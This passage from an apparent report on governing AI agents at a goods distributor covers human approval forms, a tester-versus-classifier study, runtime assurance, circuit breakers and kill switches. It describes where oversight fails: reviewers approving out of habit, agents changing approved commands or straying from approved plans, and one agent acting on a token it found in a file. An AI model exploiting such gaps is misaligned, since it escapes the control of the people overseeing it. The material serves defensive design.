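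- **Total orders for a product across all hubs and agents.** Six hubs that each order a little extra can overwhelm one supplier.

None of these directly measures agent bullwhip, because a company sees only one run of its agent. To see how other runs could have gone, it has to replay the same records through many copies of the agent without sending any orders. Comparing one decision from each copy shows how much they disagree today. To find out whether the disagreement grows, the company has to simulate several weeks for each copy, with the copy's own orders changing its stock. The worst run matters more than the mean, and 30 runs may miss it, because a disaster that happens in 1 of every 50 runs on average has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 30.

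The variance ratio and the stock position are available daily, so either could trigger a [circuit breaker](#falling-back-stopping-and-undoing-actions). The replays take longer and are more useful before a company changes the model or gives it more authority.

### From a simulated chain to a real network

The classical bullwhip effect is fairly well established among language models, at least in simulation. All five models that Zhao and colleagues tested showed it. Jiang and colleagues found it with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, in 32 runs of 20 weeks for each setup. The stronger models had lower order variance but still showed the effect.

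Agent bullwhip has much less support. Those studies measured how orders varied within a run, not how they differed between runs with identical demand, so they don't replicate the main finding of Long and colleagues. The three models in the main table of Long and colleagues' experiment are also small or dated by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might order much more steadily, but testing that would require repeated runs.

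The simulated chain is also simplified, with one product, one supplier for each tier, fixed delivery times and no contracts. A real supplier serves many customers, whose random errors may partly cancel out, but if many of them use the same model and react to the same news, their errors could add up. The growth can differ between tiers, unlike in the tripling example, and it depends heavily on delivery times. In *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a simulation of a four-tier semiconductor chain, the variance of orders grew 427-fold in total.

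Real networks also still include people, and language models simulate them poorly when the spread of outcomes matters. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used language models to repeat nine operations experiments, including a beer game. The models mostly reproduced the direction of the effects but often missed how widely human decisions vary. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the median order variance without shared information was 18.73 for their DeepSeek-V3 agents and 20.46 for one group of people, but the mean was 39 for the agents and 8,434 for the people, because a few people ordered wildly. A simulation that replaced the distributor's human buyers and suppliers with language models could therefore get the typical week about right but miss the worst weeks.

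## Human approval and supervision

Many of these controls pass a decision to a person. A buyer has to approve the sixth order once the agent reaches its daily spending limit, and the dispatcher has to decide whether to divert fifty trucks because the agent may not do so alone. This helps only if people notice bad actions, and the evidence on how well they do so when reviewing single actions is fairly discouraging.

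### Five forms of supervision

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes three common arrangements. A person can approve an action before it runs, check the result afterwards, or hear from the agent only when something looks risky. A company can also have someone approve a whole plan, or watch the agent in real time with the power to veto its actions.

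| Form of supervision | What the person sees | Time to decide | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | One command, such as sending truck 212 to Hub B | As long as the action can wait | The person approves out of habit, or approves sixty reasonable reroutes that together overfill the yard |
| Approval of a whole plan | All sixty reroutes and the new dock plan | Usually minutes | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan omits the harmful step |
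| Live monitoring with a veto | A stream of actions that are about to run or already running | The delay before each action takes effect | The person looks away, or can't read as fast as the agent acts |
| Review of samples afterwards | Completed actions and their results | Hours or days | The harm has already happened, or the harmful action isn't in the sample |
| Escalation of exceptions | Only the cases that a rule or a model has flagged | Minutes, while the action waits | Nothing flags the harmful action, or so many flags arrive that the person skims them |

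Approving a whole plan lets the dispatcher see that sixty trucks won't fit into forty spaces, which no single request would show. But the approval is of little use unless software stops the agent from deviating from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The distributor's software could compare each command with the approved plan and block any that isn't in it.

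A plan also has to be short enough to read. In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a long display that mixed an agent's steps with summaries. Displays that focused on the steps gave people useful context but could give them a reason to trust the agent too much.

Live monitoring is hard because the distributor's agent takes about fourteen actions a minute. If each action waited two minutes for a possible veto, about 28 would be waiting at any moment. Silence counts as consent, so a dispatcher who takes a phone call in effect approves whatever runs in the meantime.

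As people gain experience with agents, they seem to move from approving each action to monitoring and interrupting when needed. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber's summary of Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time and interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so over 40% of the time and interrupted it in about 9% of turns. The figures don't show whether the extra interruptions came early enough to prevent harm, and that timing matters more for a purchase order than for a code edit.

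Sampling is better at finding repeated faults than at catching rare ones. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 daily actions are harmful and a reviewer reads a random 2%. The reviewer has only about a 33% chance of seeing even one of the 20. The distributor would do better to sample chlorine moves and large orders more heavily than dock swaps.

The reviewer also needs the right evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. For a dock swap, the evidence that would expose a mistake could be the first pallet scan.

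Escalation depends on someone defining what counts as an exception. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 actions by coding agents in the role of each of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human dispatchers could easily differ too, so the distributor should write the definition down.

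*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly assigning a form of oversight to each kind of consequential action, which can differ from one kind to another. The distributor might review a sample of dock swaps, approve the whole plan for a large diversion, and approve the exact command for a large order.

### Approving one exact command

Suppose that at 14:10 the agent asks a buyer to approve the order for 8,000 units. If the buyer simply agrees that the company needs replacement stock, the agent can still change the quantity, the price or the supplier. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes tying each approval to one specific command and giving it an expiry time. The proposal is for agents that run computer infrastructure, and Narasimha hasn't measured how well it works, but it suits purchase orders too:

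1. Software outside the agent holds the order and calculates a hash from the name of the tool and all the values in the command. A hash is a short string that works as a fingerprint, because changing any value produces a different string.
2. The software shows the buyer who requested the order, the reason, the exact values and a preview of the effects.
3. If the buyer approves, the software stores the hash with the buyer's name and an expiry time, say 14:40.
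4. Just before sending the order, the software calculates the hash again. If the agent has changed 8,000 units to 9,000, the hashes differ and the order needs a new approval. It also needs one if the time is past 14:40.
5. The software marks the approval as used when it sends the order. Otherwise the agent could send the same order twice before 14:40.

The preview matters because people often can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script could look routine, but approving it would let any code hidden in the script run. In about 80 other reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts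 in a session.

The request "Order 8,000 units from the second supplier" can look just as routine. A useful preview would show the buyer that 8,000 units of the same product are already on trucks heading for Hub B. It could also show that the new order equals nearly seven weeks of sales at 1,200 units a week, and that there is a fee for cancelling it after 16:00.

These facts should come directly from the business systems, not from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. The screen could therefore show the effects first, and the agent's reason only when the buyer asks for it.

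An approval should expire sooner when the facts behind it change quickly. Approval of a reroute that relies on a yard count might need to expire after five minutes, while approval of an order for next week could last until the supplier's daily cut-off. The hash covers only the command, so if Hub A's sorter starts working again at 14:25, the approval is still valid even though the order is no longer needed. The software should repeat its checks before execution, and the buyer could approve the order "only while Hub A is closed".

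If the approval expires, the software sends nothing. That is usually safe for a purchase order, but less so when trucks are waiting outside a closed hub. For urgent decisions like that, the company needs a [fallback](#falling-back-stopping-and-undoing-actions) in case nobody answers in time.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its classifier would approve or block most of Claude Code's actions by default, and published a comparison of the classifier with human reviewers. The company had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

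Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

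| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers were a weak backup for the classifier. A company that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than with the classifier alone. If the testers had been as good at noticing the 116 commands that the classifier missed as they were overall, they would have refused about 16 of them.

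The share of dangerous commands that people caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers at different points in a session rather than tracking the same testers as they tired. Those who had answered more prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, especially for such a large drop.

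Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and the same announcement promotes the classifier by saying that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, so 13.6% may understate how carefully an engineer would guard a live system. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

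Besides running the experiment, the company examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

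The experiment is consistent with Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand, because an engineer examining one change to a live database has a very different task from a tester answering the fifty-first prompt of a session.

#### Why people sometimes do better

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

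The task was easier because the session was short, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and each prompt described the effect in plain language, including any amount or recipient. Some overreach was also harmless enough that people may have welcomed it. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

Yan asked another 35 people to write rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Altogether they blocked only about 40% of overreach actions. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

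The distributor could make the same mistake with its authority limits. If a manager sets most of them to "ask the dispatcher", the company has a written policy but the dispatcher still has to make nearly every decision.

### Approval rates in everyday work

In everyday use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This is consistent with people thinking harder about one large decision than about many small ones. However, these rates don't measure how well people catch dangerous actions, because someone may reject a safe plan to have the work done differently, and most single prompts probably deserve approval.

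According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 48% of active users of the command-line version had rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking for approval.

Reviewers of finished code also seem to become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. They wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

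Over the same months, approval of human-written code in those projects declined, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. They may have stopped looking closely at the agents' code, but that code may also have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality.

Mitchell and colleagues worry about a slower effect, drawing on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. The work is a position paper and reports no new experiment. As an example of the concern, a dispatcher who hasn't planned a diversion for a year would probably struggle to judge the agent's plan for sixty trucks.

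*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight of AI is theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks. There is useful field evidence from retail and logistics, but it concerns conventional algorithms that made recommendations, not agents.

### When people override algorithms in retail and logistics

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer in which merchants could override an automated tool for some products but not others. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones, probably because the tool had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants' own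 knowledge was more useful.

*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packing at warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. An algorithm told workers which box to use and how to pack it, and workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. These departures made packing slower overall. Sometimes the workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, and sometimes the instructions were too hard to follow.

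The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised field experiment, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, down from 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Overrides were therefore useful as data even when they slowed packing. If dock crews at Hub B keep moving trucks away from dock 6, the distributor should find out why before it tells them to stop.

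*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply chain companies. Human adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. Planners probably made the large changes when they knew about something specific, such as a promotion, and many of the small ones out of habit.

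These studies measured profit, packing time and forecast accuracy, so they don't show how often people stop a dangerous action. They do suggest that a person's judgement is worth having when the person knows something the agent doesn't. For example, a dispatcher who has just phoned Hub A and learned that the sorter will be running in twenty minutes can improve the agent's plan, but one who has only the agent's own data and a few seconds will probably add very little.

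### What a review costs and when it pays

Suppose the distributor escalates 5% of the agent's 20,000 daily actions and each review takes three minutes:

$$20{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 3 \text{ minutes} = 3{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 50 \text{ hours}$$

That is more work than six people could do in eight-hour shifts without a break, and many of the requests would arrive at once if a sorter failed. If the company doesn't hire enough reviewers, the ones it has will probably clear the queue by deciding faster. In Yan's experiment, the participants who approved every action averaged about eight seconds per action. At that speed, one person could get through all 1,000 requests in a little over two hours, and every action would still be recorded as approved by a human.

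A review pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay. Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of being wrong and would then cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $50. Suppose also that a review costs $12, with $2 for the reviewer's time and $10 for the delay.

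| Detection rate | Loss prevented per review | Result after the $12 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | $2.50 | −$9.50 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $6.80 | −$5.20 |
| 89% (classifier) | $44.50 | +$32.50 |

The review has to catch at least 24% of wrong actions to break even. The last row uses the classifier's 89% detection rate, so it shows what a very good review would be worth, not what the distributor can expect from a person. None of these rates comes from logistics. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the review is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds about $88,000. If the order for 8,000 units could lose the company its full price of $200,000, a review by even a fairly inattentive buyer would be worth the $12.

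A human check prevents less loss if a classifier has already checked the action. In Anthropic's experiment, people added 6 catches in 1,053 to what the classifier blocked. At that rate, a second check by a person would prevent about 28 cents of expected loss on the $50,000 action, and would be worth its cost only for losses above roughly $2.1 million. Six cases are too few for a precise figure, and a buyer with a good preview might catch many more. Still, having people recheck thousands of small actions that the classifier has allowed would make little sense.

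The formula leaves out good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses. Using it also requires putting a price on every harm, so it is poorly suited to assessing injuries. The distributor should use other grounds to decide who approves an unusual chlorine move.

Sending more actions for review can also make each review less reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. Escalating every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue, so the simulation isn't evidence about real people. The assumption may overstate reviewers' reliability, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment started at about 17%, below the simulated reviewer's minimum of 20%.

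### Giving reviewers a real decision

The distributor should ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. If it cut the 1,000 daily requests to 100, reviewers could spend half an hour on each in the same 50 hours. It could combine the sixty reroutes into one request, with a preview of Hub B's yard over the next three hours. The purchase order should stay separate, because a buyer knows things about suppliers that a dispatcher doesn't, and a large order is easy to overlook at the end of a long plan.

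The company also has to find out whether its reviewers notice bad requests, and approval rates won't show that. It can plant test cases with known answers among the real requests, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. One case might be a reroute to a full yard, and another might be an order for stock that is already on its way. The software must never run an approved test case. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that testers saw.

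Some planted cases should look odd but be correct, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. If the distributor planted ten harmful cases a day, it would have 100 after ten days. If reviewers refused 60 of those, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, and this estimate could replace the testers' 13.6% in the formula. Planting cases regularly might also keep reviewers alert, because they would expect some requests to be wrong.

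Reviewers need time and the power to refuse. A formal right to override the agent, like the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, does little for a dispatcher whose manager tracks late trucks but not bad approvals. Refusing is easier with a prepared alternative, such as diverting ten trucks and holding the rest while someone phones Hub A. The company should also record the reason for each refusal, because the dispatcher may know something missing from the agent's data.

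Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with training people to recognise their own fatigue and preserving the skills they need to judge the work. To preserve those skills, the distributor could have each dispatcher plan a diversion by hand once a month before seeing the agent's version.

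## Falling back, stopping and undoing actions

Checks and reviewers will miss some harmful actions, so the distributor also needs a way to take over from its agent, stop what it has started and repair the damage. Switching the agent off is easy, but dozens of trucks may be on the road and orders may already be with suppliers, so something else has to run the operation.

### The Simplex design

In runtime assurance, software watches a controller that nobody can fully verify and overrides it when it is about to do something unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the controller was a person, a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when a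 system called Auto GCAS calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive.

Simplex is a common design for runtime assurance, and Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. It pairs a capable but unverified controller, here the orchestration agent, with a fallback controller, a simpler and well-understood procedure that takes over when the agent can no longer be trusted. A monitor tracks the state of the operation and uses a switching rule to decide which controller is in charge.

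The switching rule has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. In *Certified Control* (2021), the recovery region is the set of states from which the fallback can always recover, and control switches at its edge. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for delay by shrinking the region by the most that the state can change between two checks.

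At Hub B, whose yard has room for 40 trucks, the trucks already on their way are like the speed of the car. Suppose the agent can divert two trucks a minute and the monitor checks every five minutes. Ten more trucks could set off before the next check, so control should switch once parked trucks and trucks on their way add up to more than:

$$40 - 2 \times 5 = 30$$

A rule that counted only parked trucks would be useless here, because the agent could divert all sixty in half an hour and the first would not arrive for two hours.

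Simplex suits software that changes often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the override again when the main controller changes, so the distributor could install a new language model without redoing that work. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system, though, and nobody has equations for 120 suppliers as good as the ones engineers have for an F-16. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting Simplex to language-model agents as an open question, since their failures come from faulty reasoning rather than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors. Simplex would probably work well for the yard, which has a countable limit, and badly for purchase orders, because no fallback can recover the money once the supplier refuses to cancel.

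### What takes over from the agent

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback only has to be a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety. It doesn't have to perform as well as the agent, so the distributor could accept longer routes and extra stock for a day.

| System | Fallback | When the fallback is itself unsafe |
|---|---|---|
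| Fleet | Yesterday's routes | Hub A is closed today, or a driver has fewer hours left than yesterday |
| Hub | Fixed dock rules: a set dock for each regular carrier, and order of arrival for the rest | Someone has blocked the set dock, or a refrigerated load is last in the queue |
| Supplier | Standard reorder points: order two weeks' stock when stock and goods on order fall below three weeks' sales | The record includes stock stuck at Hub A, so no order goes out, or it omits 8,000 units already on the road, so too many do |

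All these fallbacks are designed for an ordinary day, but the distributor is most likely to need them on an unusual one. It could prepare by storing six more route plans, each with a different hub closed.

The distributor can also check the fallback when it is needed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of its two case studies, neural networks steering groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions. The distributor could check its fallback, yesterday's routes, for driving hours and hub closures just as it checks the agent's commands, and hold any truck whose route fails.

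A fallback also gives little protection if it shares the agent's faults. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of agents, cites nuclear plants, where the main concern with digital controls is a software fault common to all identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs. If the agent is a language model, a reorder formula with its own stock feed would therefore be a better fallback than a second language model that reads the same outdated yard count.

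### Runtime Assurance Contracts

Simplex has only two settings, the agent or the fallback. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a finer scheme called a Runtime Assurance Contract, a written policy for how evidence found during a task changes what an agent may do. It specifies which actions need review, who reviews them and by when, which components may carry out each task, and who is responsible for the safe fallback.

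Each mandatory gate in the contract returns pass, fail or unknown, and the action goes ahead only if every gate passes. Otherwise the software has to retry, switch to another component, ask a person, hold a safe state or stop. For example, if the yard count for Hub B is forty minutes old, the freshness gate fails and the software requests a new count. If the feed is down, the software uses up its permitted retries and then asks a dispatcher. If no dispatcher can answer in time, it holds or stops the action, and never treats silence as approval.

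Many systems add up a risk score instead, and refuse an action when the score reaches a threshold:

$$w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + w_3 m_3 \geq \tau$$

Each *m* is a warning signal, each *w* is its weight, and *τ* is the threshold. Zabolotnii's example uses settings from a vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. If an old yard count is the only warning, the score is at most 0.45 and the truck goes. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no signals, the score makes the same decision as the gates in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which means any single warning is enough to refuse.

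#### How the contracts did in tests

Zabolotnii tested the gates on 174 constructed file changes by coding agents, half of them faulty. Of the 63 changes that the software should have blocked outright, the score with the vendor's settings let through 56 and the gates none. But a score with settings chosen in hindsight made the same decision as the gates in every case. The gates also let through 7 of the 24 changes that needed human review, until Zabolotnii improved the detectors behind them and ran the same cases again.

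The gates did much worse on new cases. Another company's model, which had not been shown the gates, wrote 124 cases, and the gates let through 35 of the 79 faulty ones. Even among the 62 faults that the detectors were meant to catch, they missed 16. Strict gates can't make up for a missing detector. If no sensor covers the road outside Hub B, no gate will fail when the queue reaches that road.

In a further test, the full contract and a separately written program with the same rules both matched the labels that two language-model judges had given to 72 simulated attempts to merge code. The contract therefore showed no advantage over another program that tracked the same things. None of those attempts ended with the software holding an action because no reviewer was available, which is the case the distributor would worry about overnight. Eighteen hand-written sequences covered this case,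 but Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected answers.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can suspend a single kind of action or everything the agent does. Narasimha would trip one after repeated failed repairs to the same object, after repeated refusals, or when an action doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. Translated to logistics, with invented limits, the triggers might look like this:

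| What the breaker measures | Limit | What it suspends |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to one truck's route | Third change in an hour | Further changes to that truck |
| Refusals for one kind of action | Five times the usual rate over ten minutes | That kind of action |
| The queue at Hub B | Still growing twenty minutes after the agent rearranged the docks | More diversions to Hub B |
| Stock plus goods on order | Eight weeks of sales | Orders for that product |
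| Wrong actions at one hub | The day's allowance | All unapproved actions at that hub |

The daily allowance comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing AI agents in companies. They borrow the error budget from the engineers who run large websites. If the distributor wants 99.9% of its 20,000 daily actions to be right, the budget is:

$$(1 - 0.999) \times 20{,}000 = 20 \text{ wrong actions}$$

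The agent's authority shrinks as it uses up its error budget. With a single budget, a wrong dock swap would count the same as a misplaced pallet of chlorine, so the distributor should keep separate budgets for different kinds of error and set the budget for chlorine errors to zero.

Telukunta and colleagues also recommend breakers between agents, because one agent's mistake can become another's input. They track the average number of further errors that each error causes, *k*. If *k* stays constant and below 1, a single error leads on average to this many errors in total, including itself:

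$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The total is 2 errors at *k* = 0.5 and 10 at *k* = 0.9, and from *k* = 1 it has no limit. A breaker between the agent that reads yard counts and the agent that orders stock would lower *k*, but the distributor would probably have to build it. Telukunta and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 22 tools for running agents and found none with full monitoring of how agents affect one another.

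#### The time available

A breaker or a person can prevent harm only if detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the action together take less time than the harm does:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose the agent places a bad order and the supplier will set the stock aside in an hour. If the distributor detects the problem in five minutes, a buyer decides in ten and the cancellation takes two, the order is cancelled in time, after 17 minutes. If the warning depends on a stock record that updates every forty minutes, the total can reach 52 minutes, which leaves only eight to spare. A robot that restarts with someone in the aisle may hit them within a second or two. No dispatcher can react that quickly, so the robot needs its own sensor that stops it directly.

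Meanwhile, an agent that takes 20,000 actions a day will take about 139 more during a ten-minute delay. Most would be harmless, but if the fault is an outdated yard count, many could repeat the same mistake. The breaker should therefore suspend the affected actions first, then a person can decide whether to resume them. A false alarm would only delay those actions by ten minutes, as long as the fallback covers anything urgent.

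### The Knight Capital loss

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million in August 2012 because it could not stop a faulty program quickly. No AI was involved. The details come from the settlement order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the loss developed like this:

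1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
2. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag which had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
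3. On 1 August, from about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.
5. Senior staff saw a large position growing in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits, and it lagged when volume was high.
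6. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Its eventual loss averaged more than $10 million for each minute the router ran.

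The emails could have given Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before trading opened. Knight took far too long to decide because, as the SEC found, it had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of its trading groups did have strategies that shut down automatically at a loss limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control. The sixth step also shows that returning to the previous version can be unsafe, because here that version contained the fault.

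#### The controls that US rules require

Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to the markets. They must have:

- limits on total credit and capital that stop further orders once a firm or customer reaches them;
- checks that reject orders of the wrong price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
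- controls to ensure that they meet their other regulatory requirements;
- a written description of these controls, a regular review of whether they work, and a yearly certification by the chief executive.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule doesn't apply to a distributor's purchase orders, but its first two requirements closely resemble the [spending caps and duplicate checks](#checks-on-each-action-before-it-executes) that the distributor's agent needs. Knight's case also shows why these checks belong at the last point before an order leaves. Its router created the bad orders after the customers' orders had passed several controls further upstream.

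### Stopping, cancelling and revoking access

The distributor can stop its agent in several ways, and each leaves something running.

To stop new actions, the software in front of the business systems refuses further commands. Trucks that the agent has already diverted keep driving, and the orders it has placed still stand. Cancelling actions in progress means recalling those trucks and withdrawing those orders, but each recall is a new action that can also do harm. For example, a driver who turns back after two hours may run out of driving time.

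Revoking access means the business systems no longer accept the agent's credential. Narasimha recommends a kill switch that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its program, cuts its network connections and ends its open sessions in one step. If every command must pass through one gateway, revoking the identity there blocks the agent's commands even if its program is still running. Revocation would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, because that agent used a token it had found in a file. It also does not end a daily repeat order that a supplier has already accepted. An agent whose access is revoked cannot clean up, so the fallback controller needs its own credential to cancel orders and redirect trucks.

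#### A full stop halfway through the Hub A plan

Suppose the agent sends the reroutes first and plans to rearrange the docks afterwards. At 14:20, after the agent has diverted 36 of the 60 trucks, a breaker stops everything, and the stop itself creates a hazard. The 36 trucks are heading to a hub where they have no dock slots. They fit in the yard, but refrigerated loads may not wait there, and the drivers' hours are running out. The other 24 trucks are still heading for Hub A, where the sorter is broken.

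*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests a way to prevent this. The framework checks whether a vehicle could still complete its mission after each command, given the remaining checkpoints and budget. For the distributor, the check would test whether a diverted truck can still unload somewhere before its driver runs out of hours. The agent could pass the check by handling one truck at a time and reserving a slot at Hub B before sending each reroute. Every diverted truck would then have a slot whenever the agent was stopped, and a stop between the reservation and the reroute would leave only an unused slot.

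The breaker also needs to be more selective. It could immediately block new plans and diversions, while the fallback controller finds docks for trucks already on the road.

### Undoing a plan in reverse

No single command can roll back trucks, docks and supplier orders together. Software engineers handle such cases with a saga, a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. A compensating action offsets an earlier action that cannot simply be reversed. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

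Hub B can take only 40 trucks, so suppose that a workable plan sends the other 20 to Hub C:

| Step | Action | Compensating action | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve yard places and dock slots at Hubs B and C | Release them | Until the trucks arrive |
| 2 | Reroute the 60 trucks | Send them back or to another hub | While the drivers have enough hours |
| 3 | Order 8,000 units from the second supplier | Cancel the order | Free until 16:00, for a fee until 18:00, then not at all |

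If Hub A's sorter starts working again at 15:00, the distributor can still undo everything. It cancels the order for free, turns back the trucks that have hours to spare, and then releases their slots. It undoes the steps in reverse because releasing the slots first would leave trucks on the road with nowhere to unload.

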